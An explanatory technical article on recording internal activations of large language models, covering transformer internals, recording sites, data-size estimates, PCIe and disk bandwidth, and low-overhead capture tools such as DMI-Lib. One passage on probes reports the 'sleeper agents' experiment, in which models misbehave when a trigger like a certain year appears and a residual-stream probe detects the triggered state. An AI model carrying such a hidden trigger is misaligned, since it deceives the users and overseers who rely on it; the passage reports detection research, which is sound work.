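# Recording the internal activations of large language models at scale

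## What is recorded from a language model, and what are the recordings for?

A large language model is a neural network that repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same from one text to the next, but the model computes new activations for each text, and the software soon reuses the memory that held them. Activation harvesting means running a model over a body of text and saving chosen activations before the software overwrites them. Researchers do this mostly for interpretability, the attempt to find out what a model represents and computes internally. Engineers also do it to make models generate text faster.

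### One token's path through the model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test sentence that helps show how the parts work: "While John and Mary were working at the office, John gave a notebook to". The small open model Qwen3-0.6B correctly continues it with "Mary".

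The model first looks up the token's row in an embedding matrix, which gives a vector of d numbers. The number d is the model's width; in the larger Qwen3-8B it is 4,096. At this point the two Johns have the same vector, because recent models, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, typically bring in a token's position only later, inside attention. The vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Engineers often call it the hidden state. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer updates the residual stream x in two steps:

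x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention carries information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads (16 in Qwen3-0.6B), and each head computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. For the second "John", a head compares that token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. Each comparison gives a score q·k/√d_head, where d_head is the number of entries in each of these vectors. The head turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, sums the values using these weights, and adds the result to the residual stream after one more matrix multiplication. The weights for all pairs of tokens form the head's attention pattern. Yu and colleagues found a head in layer 2 whose pattern links the second "John" to the first.

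The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to width d. Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which have many MLPs in each layer and send each token through only a few of them.

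After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. At the position of "John", these probabilities are for the word after "John". The model predicts "Mary" only at the last token, "to", where attention has added information from earlier positions to the residual stream.

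### Recording sites

Every quantity along this path can be recorded. The software in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) can record three per layer: the output of attention, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream at the end of the layer. Each consists of d numbers per token. Yu and colleagues also record queries, keys, values and the long vector inside the MLP.

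Attention patterns are harder to record. A text of T tokens gives each head a T × T matrix, so the data grow with the square of the text's length. Fast attention software also avoids writing that matrix to memory. FlashAttention, a common example, fuses the steps of attention into a single GPU program, and Yu and colleagues could not access the patterns without modifying that program. For the sentence about John and Mary, they switched to ordinary, unfused attention.

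In the strict sense, which Zhang and colleagues use, a neuron is one unit of the long vector inside an MLP, together with the weights that feed it and the weights that carry its effect back to the residual stream. Many studies record the residual stream instead, because single neurons often don't represent a single concept. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic when two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing its activation alters behaviour related to both. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so a feature corresponds to a direction that runs across many coordinates. On that view, it makes sense to look for directions, and the residual stream suits this search because it has fewer numbers per token than the neurons do and contains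 the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

This reasoning is good but not conclusive. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for all the features. They also note recent evidence that the long MLP vector is more interpretable than the narrower spaces around it. In addition, the residual stream is a sum, so nobody can tell from its value after layer 20 alone which head or MLP contributed what. A researcher who cares about one component has to record that component.

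### Prefill, decode and the route to disk

A model runs in two phases. During prefill, it processes all tokens of a given text in parallel. During decode, it generates new tokens one at a time, since each depends on the one before. Decode takes significantly longer per token. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of recording from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking, explains that the GPU (the processor that runs the model) mostly waits on memory during decode, while prefill keeps its arithmetic units busy.

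Most recording can happen during prefill instead of decode. Even a researcher who wants activations from the model's own answers can generate the answers first and then run prefill over the finished transcripts. The activations will be the same apart from small rounding differences, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The exception is any use that must act during generation, such as a monitor that stops a harmful reply halfway.

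During decode, the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in GPU memory, in the KV cache, because recomputing them at every step would make decode even slower. A blog post, *Memory bandwidth and latency for KV load* (2025), calculates that a 32-layer model storing 1,024 numbers each for keys and values per layer, at two bytes per number, needs 32 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. GPUs work efficiently only on large amounts of data at once, so serving software processes many texts together in a batch, and each text has its own cache. *The GPU Memory Wall in LLM Serving* points out that the cache competes with the model's weights for limited GPU memory. Recorded activations take up the same memory, so they have to be moved out of it quickly.

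The activations move from GPU memory to host memory, the memory of the server's CPU, usually over a PCIe link. The CPU then writes them to a solid-state drive. The table gives typical speeds and the time one terabyte would take at each. The figures for the H100 GPU, PCIe 5.0 and the drive come from Spheron, a vendor of GPU cloud services, and the PCIe 4.0 figure comes from *Memory bandwidth and latency for KV load*. The Rubin figure comes from NVIDIA's specifications. The GH200 is a chip package that joins a CPU and a GPU directly, and its figure is half of the 900 GB/s that NVIDIA quotes for both directions together.

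| Step | Hardware | Bandwidth | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within GPU memory | H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 0.3 s |
| Within GPU memory | Rubin | 19.2 TB/s | 0.05 s |
| GPU to host memory | PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes | 32 GB/s | 31 s |
| GPU to host memory | PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 63 GB/s | 16 s |
| GPU to host memory | GH200 direct link | 450 GB/s | 2 s |
| Host memory to disk | One PCIe 4.0 drive | 7 GB/s | 143 s |

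On an H100 server with PCIe 5.0, the link to the host is about fifty times slower than GPU memory, and a single drive is nine times slower than the link. Yu and colleagues treat PCIe as the limit on continuous recording. That holds if the data stay in host memory or if the server spreads them over enough drives. With only one drive of the kind in the table, the drive is the limit. Newer hardware mostly speeds up the link. NVIDIA lists 1.8 TB/s between the CPU and the two GPUs of a Vera Rubin superchip, but this doesn't speed up writes to the drive.

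### Who uses the recordings

Schmitt-Ulms observes in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, a post about a widely used open-source inference engine, that a hidden state is valid only in the context of the tokens before it. The model must therefore process each text in order, whatever the recordings are for. Whether the saved vectors must also stay in order depends on their use.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property from activations, for example whether a statement is true. It usually needs little data. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when a trigger, such as a certain year, appears in the prompt. The experimenters used a small set of paired prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They recorded the residual stream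 at the last token only and subtracted the average for "no" from the average for "yes". The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing gives 50%. A probe like this needs only one layer and one vector per prompt, and the examples can be in any order as long as each keeps its label. Comparing layers requires recording at each one. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, which is enough for a detector, but not that the model uses it.

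A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes far more. It is a small network that rewrites each activation h as a combination of a few learned features. An encoder turns h into a long vector z of feature strengths, mostly zeros, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises using many features. No one labels anything in advance, so the network has to see enough text for rare features to turn up. Goodfire puts the need at tens of millions of tokens for smaller models and billions for the largest, and recorded 3 billion tokens at a single layer for a first SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking. These are one company's working figures, without a controlled comparison behind them. Each vector counts as a separate training example, so the vectors can be shuffled freely, though researchers need a note of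 where each came from if they want to look up the passages that activate a feature. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, which is a reason to train several on one recording.

Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they predict a component's output, usually an MLP's, from its input. They require recordings from two sites per layer, with each token's input matched to its output. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers, requires these pairs from every layer at once. Its vectors can still be shuffled, as long as all the vectors for a token stay together.

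Lenses translate activations into the model's vocabulary. The oldest, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as though the model stopped there, to show which tokens it would favour. This requires no training and works on a single prompt, though researchers usually record every layer to see how a prediction forms. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by comparing the corrected prediction with the model's final one, so training it requires the residual stream at many layers and the final output for the same tokens. The demand for computation and memory comes more from the training than from the number of recordings. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) note that the corrections grow with the square of the model's width and that comparing predictions over the whole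 vocabulary uses most of the memory. Before their work, lenses had been trained on models of at most 20 billion parameters. A more recent type, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes at one layer affect the final layer at the same and later positions. Computing these derivatives requires running the model, so saved activations are not enough.

Much of the practical demand for recording tools comes from training draft models, which is unrelated to interpretability. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in parallel, which Schmitt-Ulms says can make decoding two to five times faster. Recent draft models work better when they receive hidden states from several layers of the large model, so training them requires a large set of these states along with the large model's outputs. Schmitt-Ulms's example for Qwen3-8B records four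 layers. Order matters here because the draft model learns to continue a sequence, so the recording has to keep each sequence whole.

### Why text access is not enough

An ordinary text API, the interface through which companies sell the use of their models, returns text and sometimes probabilities for a few tokens, but not activations. To record activations, a researcher must either have the weights and run the model, or have access to the machine on which someone else runs it.

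Yu and colleagues found that the built-in options of Hugging Face's popular model library return hidden states, attention patterns and logits, but not queries or MLP activations. To record those, even people running the model themselves have to insert code into it. Engines that support recording directly seldom return the data with the reply. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that the activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B over a text of about 8,000 tokens come to 268 MB. This is too much to return in a response, so vLLM saves the activations to a file on the server and returns the file's location. The person who sent the text needs access to that disk to read the file. When a company keeps its weights private, only its staff and any outsiders it admits can make such recordings. Everyone else works on models with open weights, as Goodfire did with Kimi K2 Thinking.

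## How much data does a recording produce?

Four numbers determine the size of a recording:

bytes = tokens × sites × values per site × bytes per value

The number of tokens includes only those whose activations the researcher keeps, which may be far fewer than the model processes. A site is one place in one layer, so recording the residual stream after each of 32 layers means recording 32 sites. At most sites the number of values is the width d, and each value usually takes two bytes (16 bits) or four (32 bits). The formula leaves out labels such as each token's position in its document, but these take only a few bytes, compared with several thousand for the vector.

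### Checking the formula against published recordings

Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, so at 16 bits per value one site produces 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes per token. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of this model, compares those 8 KB with two bytes for the token itself, making the activations 4,096 times larger. But two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, and Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000. With the more usual four bytes per token, the activations are 2,048 times larger. A billion tokens then take 4 GB as token IDs and 8.2 TB as activations from one site.

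He and colleagues worked with four vectors in each of the 32 layers: the residual stream at the end of the layer, the output of attention, and the input and output of the MLP. At 8,192 bytes per vector, these 128 sites produce 1,048,576 bytes, or about a megabyte, for each token (a word or part of a word). Saving all of them for a billion tokens would take more than a petabyte (PB, a thousand terabytes). The team estimates that saving activations in advance would need about 2 TB, enough for roughly 244 million vectors. Recording the last token of each of 1,000 prompts at one site, for a probe, takes only 8.2 MB.

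The largest published recordings come from Google. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, report that 8 billion tokens at one site of Gemma 2 9B take about 100 TiB at 32-bit precision. The model's width is 3,584, so the formula gives

8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 ≈ 115 × 10¹² bytes

or 115 TB. The two figures agree once the units match, because a tebibyte (TiB) is 2⁴⁰ bytes, about 10% more than a terabyte, and 115 TB is 104 TiB.

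Lieberum and colleagues recorded three sites in every layer of two models, one with 26 layers and one with 42, for a total of 204 sites. For 8 billion tokens per model, the formula gives about 18 PiB (a pebibyte is 1,024 TiB), and they report about 17. The estimate counts d numbers per vector, which is slightly wrong for attention, because they recorded the heads' outputs before the matrix multiplication that returns them to width d. Including some longer runs and a third model, they saved about 20 PiB. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the successor project, on the Gemma 3 models, used about 110 PB of storage.

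If Schmitt-Ulms's text has 8,192 tokens, the formula also gives his figure of 268 MB for four layers of Qwen3-8B (8,192 × 4 × 4,096 × 2 = 268,435,456 bytes).

Goodfire's recording of 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking is harder to check because the company gives neither the width nor the precision. Moonshot AI, which developed the model, lists a width of 7,168 in its model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*. NVIDIA's documentation for its training software, *bridge.models.kimi.kimi_provider*, gives the same value for the Kimi K2 architecture. If each value takes 16 bits, one layer produces 14,336 bytes per token, or 43 TB for 3 billion tokens.

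Goodfire reports about 33 TB after compression, or about 12 bits per value. That is 23% less than the 43 TB that uncompressed 16-bit values would take. This saving is plausible for 16-bit numbers. The common format bfloat16 uses eight of its 16 bits for the exponent, which gives the rough magnitude of a value. If most values in a vector have similar magnitudes, these bits repeat a lot and compress well. Other precisions fit the report less well. An 8-bit recording would take only 21.5 TB before compression, and a 32-bit one would take 86 TB, so compression would have had to remove more than 60% of it.

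Moonshot AI stores the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking's experts, the many alternative MLPs in each layer, at 4 bits each. A trillion weights at that size would take about half a terabyte, so the uncompressed recording of one layer is some 86 times as large as the model. The 4-bit format makes the model easier to fit on a server, but it applies only to weights, so it doesn't shrink the activations.

### More layers, or neurons instead of the residual stream

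Goodfire recorded one of 61 layers. Recording the residual stream after every layer would take 874,496 bytes per token, or 2.6 PB for the same 3 billion tokens. Adding the attention and MLP outputs from every layer would triple that to 7.9 PB. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2* that when one network is trained on activations from several layers at once, the input for each training batch also grows in proportion to the number of layers.

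Each layer has more neurons than the residual stream has values. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 14,336 neurons per layer for the 8B model, 3.5 times the width of its residual stream. The ratio is also 3.5 for the 70B model and 3.25 for the 405B model. These models use SwiGLU, which computes the neuron activations as the elementwise product of two vectors. Recording both vectors as well as their product triples the number of values to store.

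In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of neurons to record depends on how many experts each token uses. Kimi K2 Thinking has 384 experts in each of its 61 layers except one, and sends each token through eight of them plus a shared expert. Each expert has 2,048 neurons, so a token uses 9 × 2,048 = 18,432 neurons per layer, about 2.6 times the model's width. The remaining layer has an ordinary MLP, also with 18,432 neurons in NVIDIA's configuration. Recording the neurons in use across all 61 layers would take 2.2 MB per token, or 6.7 PB for 3 billion tokens.

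The recording would also have to include which experts each token used, because the same position in the file can hold values from different neurons for different tokens. This would add about 16 bytes per token per layer. A simpler format with a place for every neuron in every expert would not need this information, but it would store 788,480 values per token per layer, almost all of them zero, and the file would be 43 times as large.

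### Attention patterns

Unlike the recordings described so far, which grow in proportion to the amount of text, attention patterns grow with the square of each text's length. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a text of T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 weights per head, or roughly T²/2.

The patterns are small for short texts. The sentence about John and Mary has 15 tokens if each word and the comma is one token, so each head produces 120 weights. In one layer with H heads, the patterns contain about H × T²/2 numbers and the residual stream contains T × d, so the patterns are larger when T exceeds 2d/H. In all three Llama models d/H is 128, which puts the threshold at about 256 tokens, less than a page of text.

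Llama 3.1 models accept texts of up to 128K tokens, as *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) notes. Take a single text of 131,072 tokens and the smallest of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. At 16 bits, the sizes are:

- one head: 131,072 × 131,073 / 2 × 2 bytes ≈ 17.2 GB
- all 1,024 heads: about 17.6 TB
- the residual stream after all 32 layers: 131,072 × 32 × 8,192 bytes ≈ 34.4 GB

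The attention patterns of two heads produce as much data as the whole residual stream. For one text, a solid-state drive that writes 7 GB per second would need about five seconds to store the residual stream and 42 minutes to store all the attention patterns.

The total size of the attention patterns also depends on the length at which researchers cut off documents. He et al. limited documents to 1,024 tokens. At that length, the attention patterns of Llama-3.1-8B average about 1 MB per token, four times the residual stream from all layers. At 131,072 tokens, the model's maximum, they average 134 MB per token. A billion tokens would therefore produce about 1 PB of attention patterns in 1,024-token documents and 134 PB in 131,072-token documents.

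*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes attention's computation and memory use as growing quadratically with sequence length. Recording attention patterns brings back the quadratic memory use that FlashAttention was designed to remove.

Researchers can store queries and keys instead of attention patterns and compute any head's pattern later, provided they record the vectors after the model has added position information. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and eight key heads per layer, and each vector has 128 numbers. Each token therefore produces 40 × 128 = 5,120 values per layer. Across all layers, the text of 131,072 tokens takes 43 GB, about 400 times less than the patterns.

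Newer architectures also reduce the number of patterns. Kimi K3, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes as the largest open-weight release at the time of writing, uses full attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens, so they have no T × T pattern to record. The patterns in the 24 full-attention layers still grow quadratically with the length of the text. The model's card, *Kimi K3*, lists 96 heads and a context of a million tokens. If every full-attention layer has 96 heads, a text of maximum length would produce 2.3 PB of patterns, compared with 8.9 PB if all 93 layers used full attention.

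### Why width grows more slowly than parameter count

A larger model produces more data per token, but the increase is much smaller than the increase in parameters. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) gives an approximate count of the parameters in a Llama-style model, leaving out the embeddings:

N ≈ L × (4d² + 3 × d × d_mlp)

L is the number of layers and d_mlp is the number of neurons in each MLP. The first term counts the four d × d attention matrices. Three produce the queries, keys and values, and the fourth converts the heads' results back to width d. The second term counts the three d × d_mlp MLP matrices. Two produce the factors in SwiGLU, and the third converts the result back to width d. With d_mlp = 3.5d, the formula becomes N ≈ 14.5 × L × d², which gives 7.8 billion for Llama-3.1-8B. The formula overestimates the two larger Llama models by 11% and 15%, mainly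 because their heads share keys and values, which makes the key and value matrices smaller.

Parameters therefore grow with the square of the width and with the number of layers, while a vector in the residual stream grows only with the width. The model multiplies and adds once for each weight it uses, so the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used. Doubling the width of a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, roughly quadruples the computation but only doubles the data at each site.

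The next table gives the sizes at 16-bit precision. Active parameters are those used to process each token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the parameter counts for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and *LIMINAL* (2025) gives the width and number of layers for DeepSeek-V3. The row for A.X K2, a Korean model, comes from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

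| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers | Width | Bytes per token, one layer | Bytes per token, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.26 MB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 1.31 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 4.13 MB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 61 | 7,168 | 14,336 | 0.87 MB |
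| A.X K2 | 688B | 33B | 61 | 7,168 | 14,336 | 0.87 MB |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04T | 32.6B | 61 | 7,168 | 14,336 | 0.87 MB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 93 | 7,168 | 14,336 | 1.33 MB |

The largest Llama model (405B) has about 51 times as many parameters as the smallest (8B), but it is only four times as wide and has about four times as many layers. Recording one layer therefore produces four times as much data, and recording every layer produces about 16 times as much. Relative to the computation, the 405B model produces about a thirteenth as much data as the 8B model when one layer is recorded, and about a third as much when all layers are recorded.

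The four mixture-of-experts models all have the same width, although the largest has more than four times as many parameters as the smallest. Developers can enlarge such a model by adding experts without widening the residual stream. A.X K2 has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, but both have 33 billion active parameters. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but one of its layers produces less than half as much data per token as one layer of Llama.

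Adding experts gives less of an advantage when data is compared with computation, because computation depends on the active parameters. Kimi K2 has about 15 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B but uses fewer than half as many for each token. Its vectors are only slightly shorter, so it produces nearly twice as much data per unit of computation. The total parameter count still affects the cost of running the model, because all the experts have to fit in memory, which determines how many GPUs a researcher needs.

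The number of tokens can outweigh all of this. Goodfire's rule of thumb implies that sparse autoencoders for the largest models need about a hundred times as many tokens as those for smaller models. Each vector, however, is only 75% larger in Kimi K2 than in Llama 3.1 8B. If the rule is right, recordings from larger models are bigger mainly because they need to cover more text.

The last table compares calculated sizes with reported ones, all in decimal units. The precision for Kimi K2 Thinking is assumed to be 16 bits, as above.

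| Model | Tokens | Sites | Precision | Calculated size | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | Residual stream, 1 layer | 16-bit | 8.2 MB | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,192 | Residual stream, 4 layers | 16-bit | 268 MB | 268 MB (Schmitt-Ulms) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | Residual stream, 32 layers | 16-bit | 34 GB | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072, in one text | Attention patterns, 1,024 heads | 16-bit | 17.6 TB | – |
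| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3 billion | Residual stream, 1 layer | 16-bit | 43 TB | 33 TB, compressed (Goodfire) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 billion | 1 site | 32-bit | 115 TB | About 110 TB (Lieberum and colleagues) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3 billion | Residual stream, 61 layers | 16-bit | 2.6 PB | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3 billion | Neurons in use, 61 layers | 16-bit | 6.7 PB | – |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 8 billion each | 204 sites | 32-bit | 20 PB | About 19 PB (Lieberum and colleagues) |

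## Why does recording slow a model down, and how can the slowdown be avoided?

When recording slows a model down, the cause is usually software that makes the GPU wait or switches off the optimisations that made the model fast. The link between GPU and host memory is some fifty times slower than GPU memory, but in most recordings it has capacity to spare.

### Required bandwidth

The bandwidth that a recording needs is the number of bytes per token times the number of tokens the model processes per second. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second while recording one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking on a server with eight GPUs. If each vector takes 14,336 bytes, this requires

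14,000 × 14,336 ≈ 0.2 × 10⁹ bytes per second

or 0.2 GB/s. The table extends the calculation to larger recordings. It assumes that the model keeps the same speed and that all the data leave through one GPU's PCIe 5.0 link, at 63 GB/s.

| Recorded from Kimi K2 Thinking | Data per token | Required bandwidth | Share of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, 1 layer | 14 KB | 0.2 GB/s | 0.3% |
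| Residual stream, 61 layers | 0.87 MB | 12 GB/s | 19% |
| Neurons in use, 61 layers | 2.2 MB | 31 GB/s | 50% |
| Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, 61 layers | 2.6 MB | 37 GB/s | 58% |

Even the largest of these fits. The disk becomes a problem earlier, since a single drive that writes 7 GB/s can't keep up with 12 GB/s.

Small models come closer to filling the link because they process more tokens per second. Recording all 128 sites that He and colleagues used in Llama-3.1-8B produces about a megabyte per token, which fills the link at 60,000 tokens per second. Attention patterns average 134 MB per token at the model's maximum text length, so the link can carry them for only 470 tokens per second.

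Good software should be able to record activations with almost no slowdown as long as the recording needs less bandwidth than the link provides. Above that limit, the software must either slow the model down or discard data.

Transferring the data may explain very little of the slowdown from recording. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference engine, using a debugging feature that copies every layer's hidden states to host memory after each step. Each new token took 9.3 ms, compared with 4.5 ms on vLLM without recording. Because the engines differ, recording may not account for the whole 4.8 ms gap. The model has 36 layers and a width of 2,560, so one token's hidden states come to less than 200 KB. A PCIe 5.0 link transfers that much in about 3 microseconds, which is less than a thousandth of the gap.

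### Copies that make the GPU wait

A GPU executes kernels, which are short programs such as a matrix multiplication. The CPU puts them in a queue and normally stays ahead of the GPU, so the next kernel is ready when the last one ends. NVIDIA's *How to Overlap Data Transfers in CUDA C/C++* explains how a standard copy interrupts this. The CPU can launch a kernel and move on immediately, but a standard copy makes it wait until the data have arrived. In the default queue, the copy also has to wait for all earlier GPU work, and no later work can start until the copy ends. The queue is then empty, and the GPU sits idle while the CPU refills it. A hook that copies after every layer of a 36-layer model causes 36 such interruptions per decode step.

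The GPU can copy and compute at the same time if the two operations are in separate queues, called streams, and neither stream is the default one. The host memory must also be pinned, which means that the operating system may not move it. In NVIDIA's example, overlapping the copy and the computation cut the total time on a Tesla K20c from 7.1 to 4.0 ms. That GPU is more than ten years old, but current recording software still relies on streams and pinned memory.

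Pinned memory also speeds up the copy itself. A GPU can't access ordinary host memory directly, so the driver has to move the data through a temporary pinned buffer. In NVIDIA's *How to Optimize Data Transfers in CUDA C/C++*, pinned transfers from GPU to host were 2.6 times as fast on an old laptop but only 19% faster on a desktop with a better CPU. The same guide recommends combining many small transfers into one, because each transfer adds a fixed overhead, and warns that too much pinned memory leaves less for the operating system and other programs.

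### Hooks that switch off CUDA graphs and compilation

Most open models run in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. A PyTorch hook is a Python function that the library calls each time a chosen part of the model runs. Hooks are the easiest way to record activations, but they work badly with fast inference engines even when they copy no data.

During decode, the GPU runs many short kernels, and launching them one at a time can take a substantial share of each step's time. A CUDA graph avoids most of this overhead. As *CoRun* (2026) explains, the engine records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it with a single launch. The operations and memory addresses must be the same in every replay, so engines record graphs for several batch sizes and pad smaller batches to fit. For example, a batch of 31 tokens can use the graph for 32.

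A replay runs only the recorded GPU operations. A hook is a Python function, so it runs only if the engine goes back to launching kernels individually. Hooks also interfere with compilation. PyTorch's compiler turns the model's Python code into a faster program, but a Python function in the middle interrupts that program and forces a return to slower execution.

Engines usually don't use CUDA graphs for prefill, because text lengths vary too much to capture a graph for each. Goodfire recorded only during prefill, so it could do without them. Hooks slow decode the most. The developers of the plug-in *vLLM Hook* report low latency when it saves only the last token, but when it records every layer, it waits for copies to finish and prevents graph replay. At one request per second, Yu and colleagues measured a median wait for the first token of 152–252 ms, compared with 12–34 ms for vLLM alone.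 Each later token took five to eight times as long as with vLLM alone.

### Tensors that never reach GPU memory

A simple kernel reads its input from GPU memory and writes its result back. Because this traffic takes time, engineers often fuse several steps into one kernel that keeps the intermediate values in registers, the small, fast storage inside the processor. *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a fused kernel for SwiGLU that eliminates four of the eight GPU memory reads and writes in the usual method. The two vectors that SwiGLU multiplies then never reach GPU memory, so a hook cannot copy them.

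How often this matters depends on the engine. According to the same paper, vLLM and SGLang compute SwiGLU in a separate kernel by default, so MLP activations are usually available. Attention patterns are usually unavailable because FlashAttention and similar kernels are standard.

### Less room for the KV cache

Schmitt-Ulms points out that an engine has to reserve GPU memory in advance for the recorded activations of all the texts it is processing at once, which leaves less memory for the KV cache. The built-in option in Hugging Face's library keeps the activations on the GPU until the batch is finished, and it ran out of memory at a batch size of 64 in one of Yu and colleagues' tests.

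A recording buffer leaves less memory for the cache, so the engine processes fewer texts together and throughput falls, even if no single step takes longer. In the 32-layer model from the first section, whose cache takes 131,072 bytes per token, a 2 GB buffer takes the place of about 15,000 tokens. Fixing the buffer's size makes the lost cache space predictable.

Cache transfers can also compete with recording for the link. When GPU memory runs short, some engines move caches to host memory and bring them back later. *DualPace* (2026) notes that this traffic can become the bottleneck when texts are long and numerous. In *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference with KV Offloading*, Meng, Lee and Wang (2026) found that transfers accounted for 99% of the latency in such a system, while the GPUs drew 28% of their rated power. PCIe carries data in both directions at once,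 so a cache returning to the GPU interferes less with a recording than a cache leaving it, which travels in the same direction as the recording. A server that offloads caches may therefore lack the spare capacity shown in the table above.

### Asynchronous capture in DMI-Lib

DMI-Lib (short for Deep Model Inspector), a tool that Yu and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in May 2026, copies each activation twice. The first copy stays within GPU memory and takes very little time. The second crosses the link to the host in the background while the model continues. A single background copy straight to the host would not work as well, because the engine would have to leave the original tensor untouched until the transfer ended, instead of reusing its memory immediately.

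The process has seven steps:

1. The researcher adds a HookPoint to the model's code, which takes two lines. PyTorch treats it as an ordinary part of the model, but it launches a GPU kernel instead of calling back into Python. DMI-Lib installs these hooks before vLLM records its CUDA graphs, so the copying becomes part of each graph.
2. When the model reaches the hook, the kernel copies the tensor into a reserved region of GPU memory called the payload ring. A ring buffer is a fixed block of memory in which writing starts again at the beginning after reaching the end, replacing data that have already left. The model continues with the original tensor.
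3. Once the copy is complete, the kernel writes a 64-byte descriptor into a second ring, giving the data's position and length and marking them as ready. This ring sits in memory placed close to the CPU, so checking it costs little.
4. A CPU thread, the drain thread, keeps checking for new descriptors. When enough have accumulated, or a time limit has passed, it starts one combined transfer into pinned host memory.
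5. Another thread moves the data from pinned to ordinary memory and frees the pinned space. This adds a copy, but pinned memory is limited.
6. The software then works out what the data are. The bytes in the payload ring don't include the layer or the request they came from. The engine knows before each step which hooks will run and on which tokens, so DMI-Lib lists this information in a queue beforehand and matches it to the tensors in order. It restores each tensor's shape and number format and splits the batch into separate requests.
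7. Finally, the software stores the result in ClickHouse, a database.

Suppose Kimi K2 Thinking processes 8,192 tokens in one step and a researcher records one layer. The activation tensor is 117 MB. On an H100, copying it within GPU memory takes about 0.07 ms, and sending it over PCIe 5.0 takes about 1.9 ms. The model has to wait only for the copy within GPU memory.

Goodfire built much the same design in SGLang, with a staging buffer on the GPU, a ring buffer of small records and a background thread. The approach therefore isn't specific to one engine or research group.

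In ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, DMI-Lib's developers acknowledge that neither their tool nor vLLM's own extraction feature can record patterns from fused attention.

### Measured overhead

Yu and colleagues' most informative test measures the time of single steps, which separates the causes of the slowdown. They ran Qwen3-1.7B on a workstation with RTX 4090 GPUs, using a batch of 64 texts of 128 tokens each. Each run had one prefill step followed by ten decode steps, and they took the median of five runs. The table gives the extra time compared with running the same model without recording.

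| Method | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.36% | 5.05% |
| DMI-Lib with Python callbacks instead of the GPU ring | 21.63% | 63.67% |
| Hugging Face's built-in option | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |

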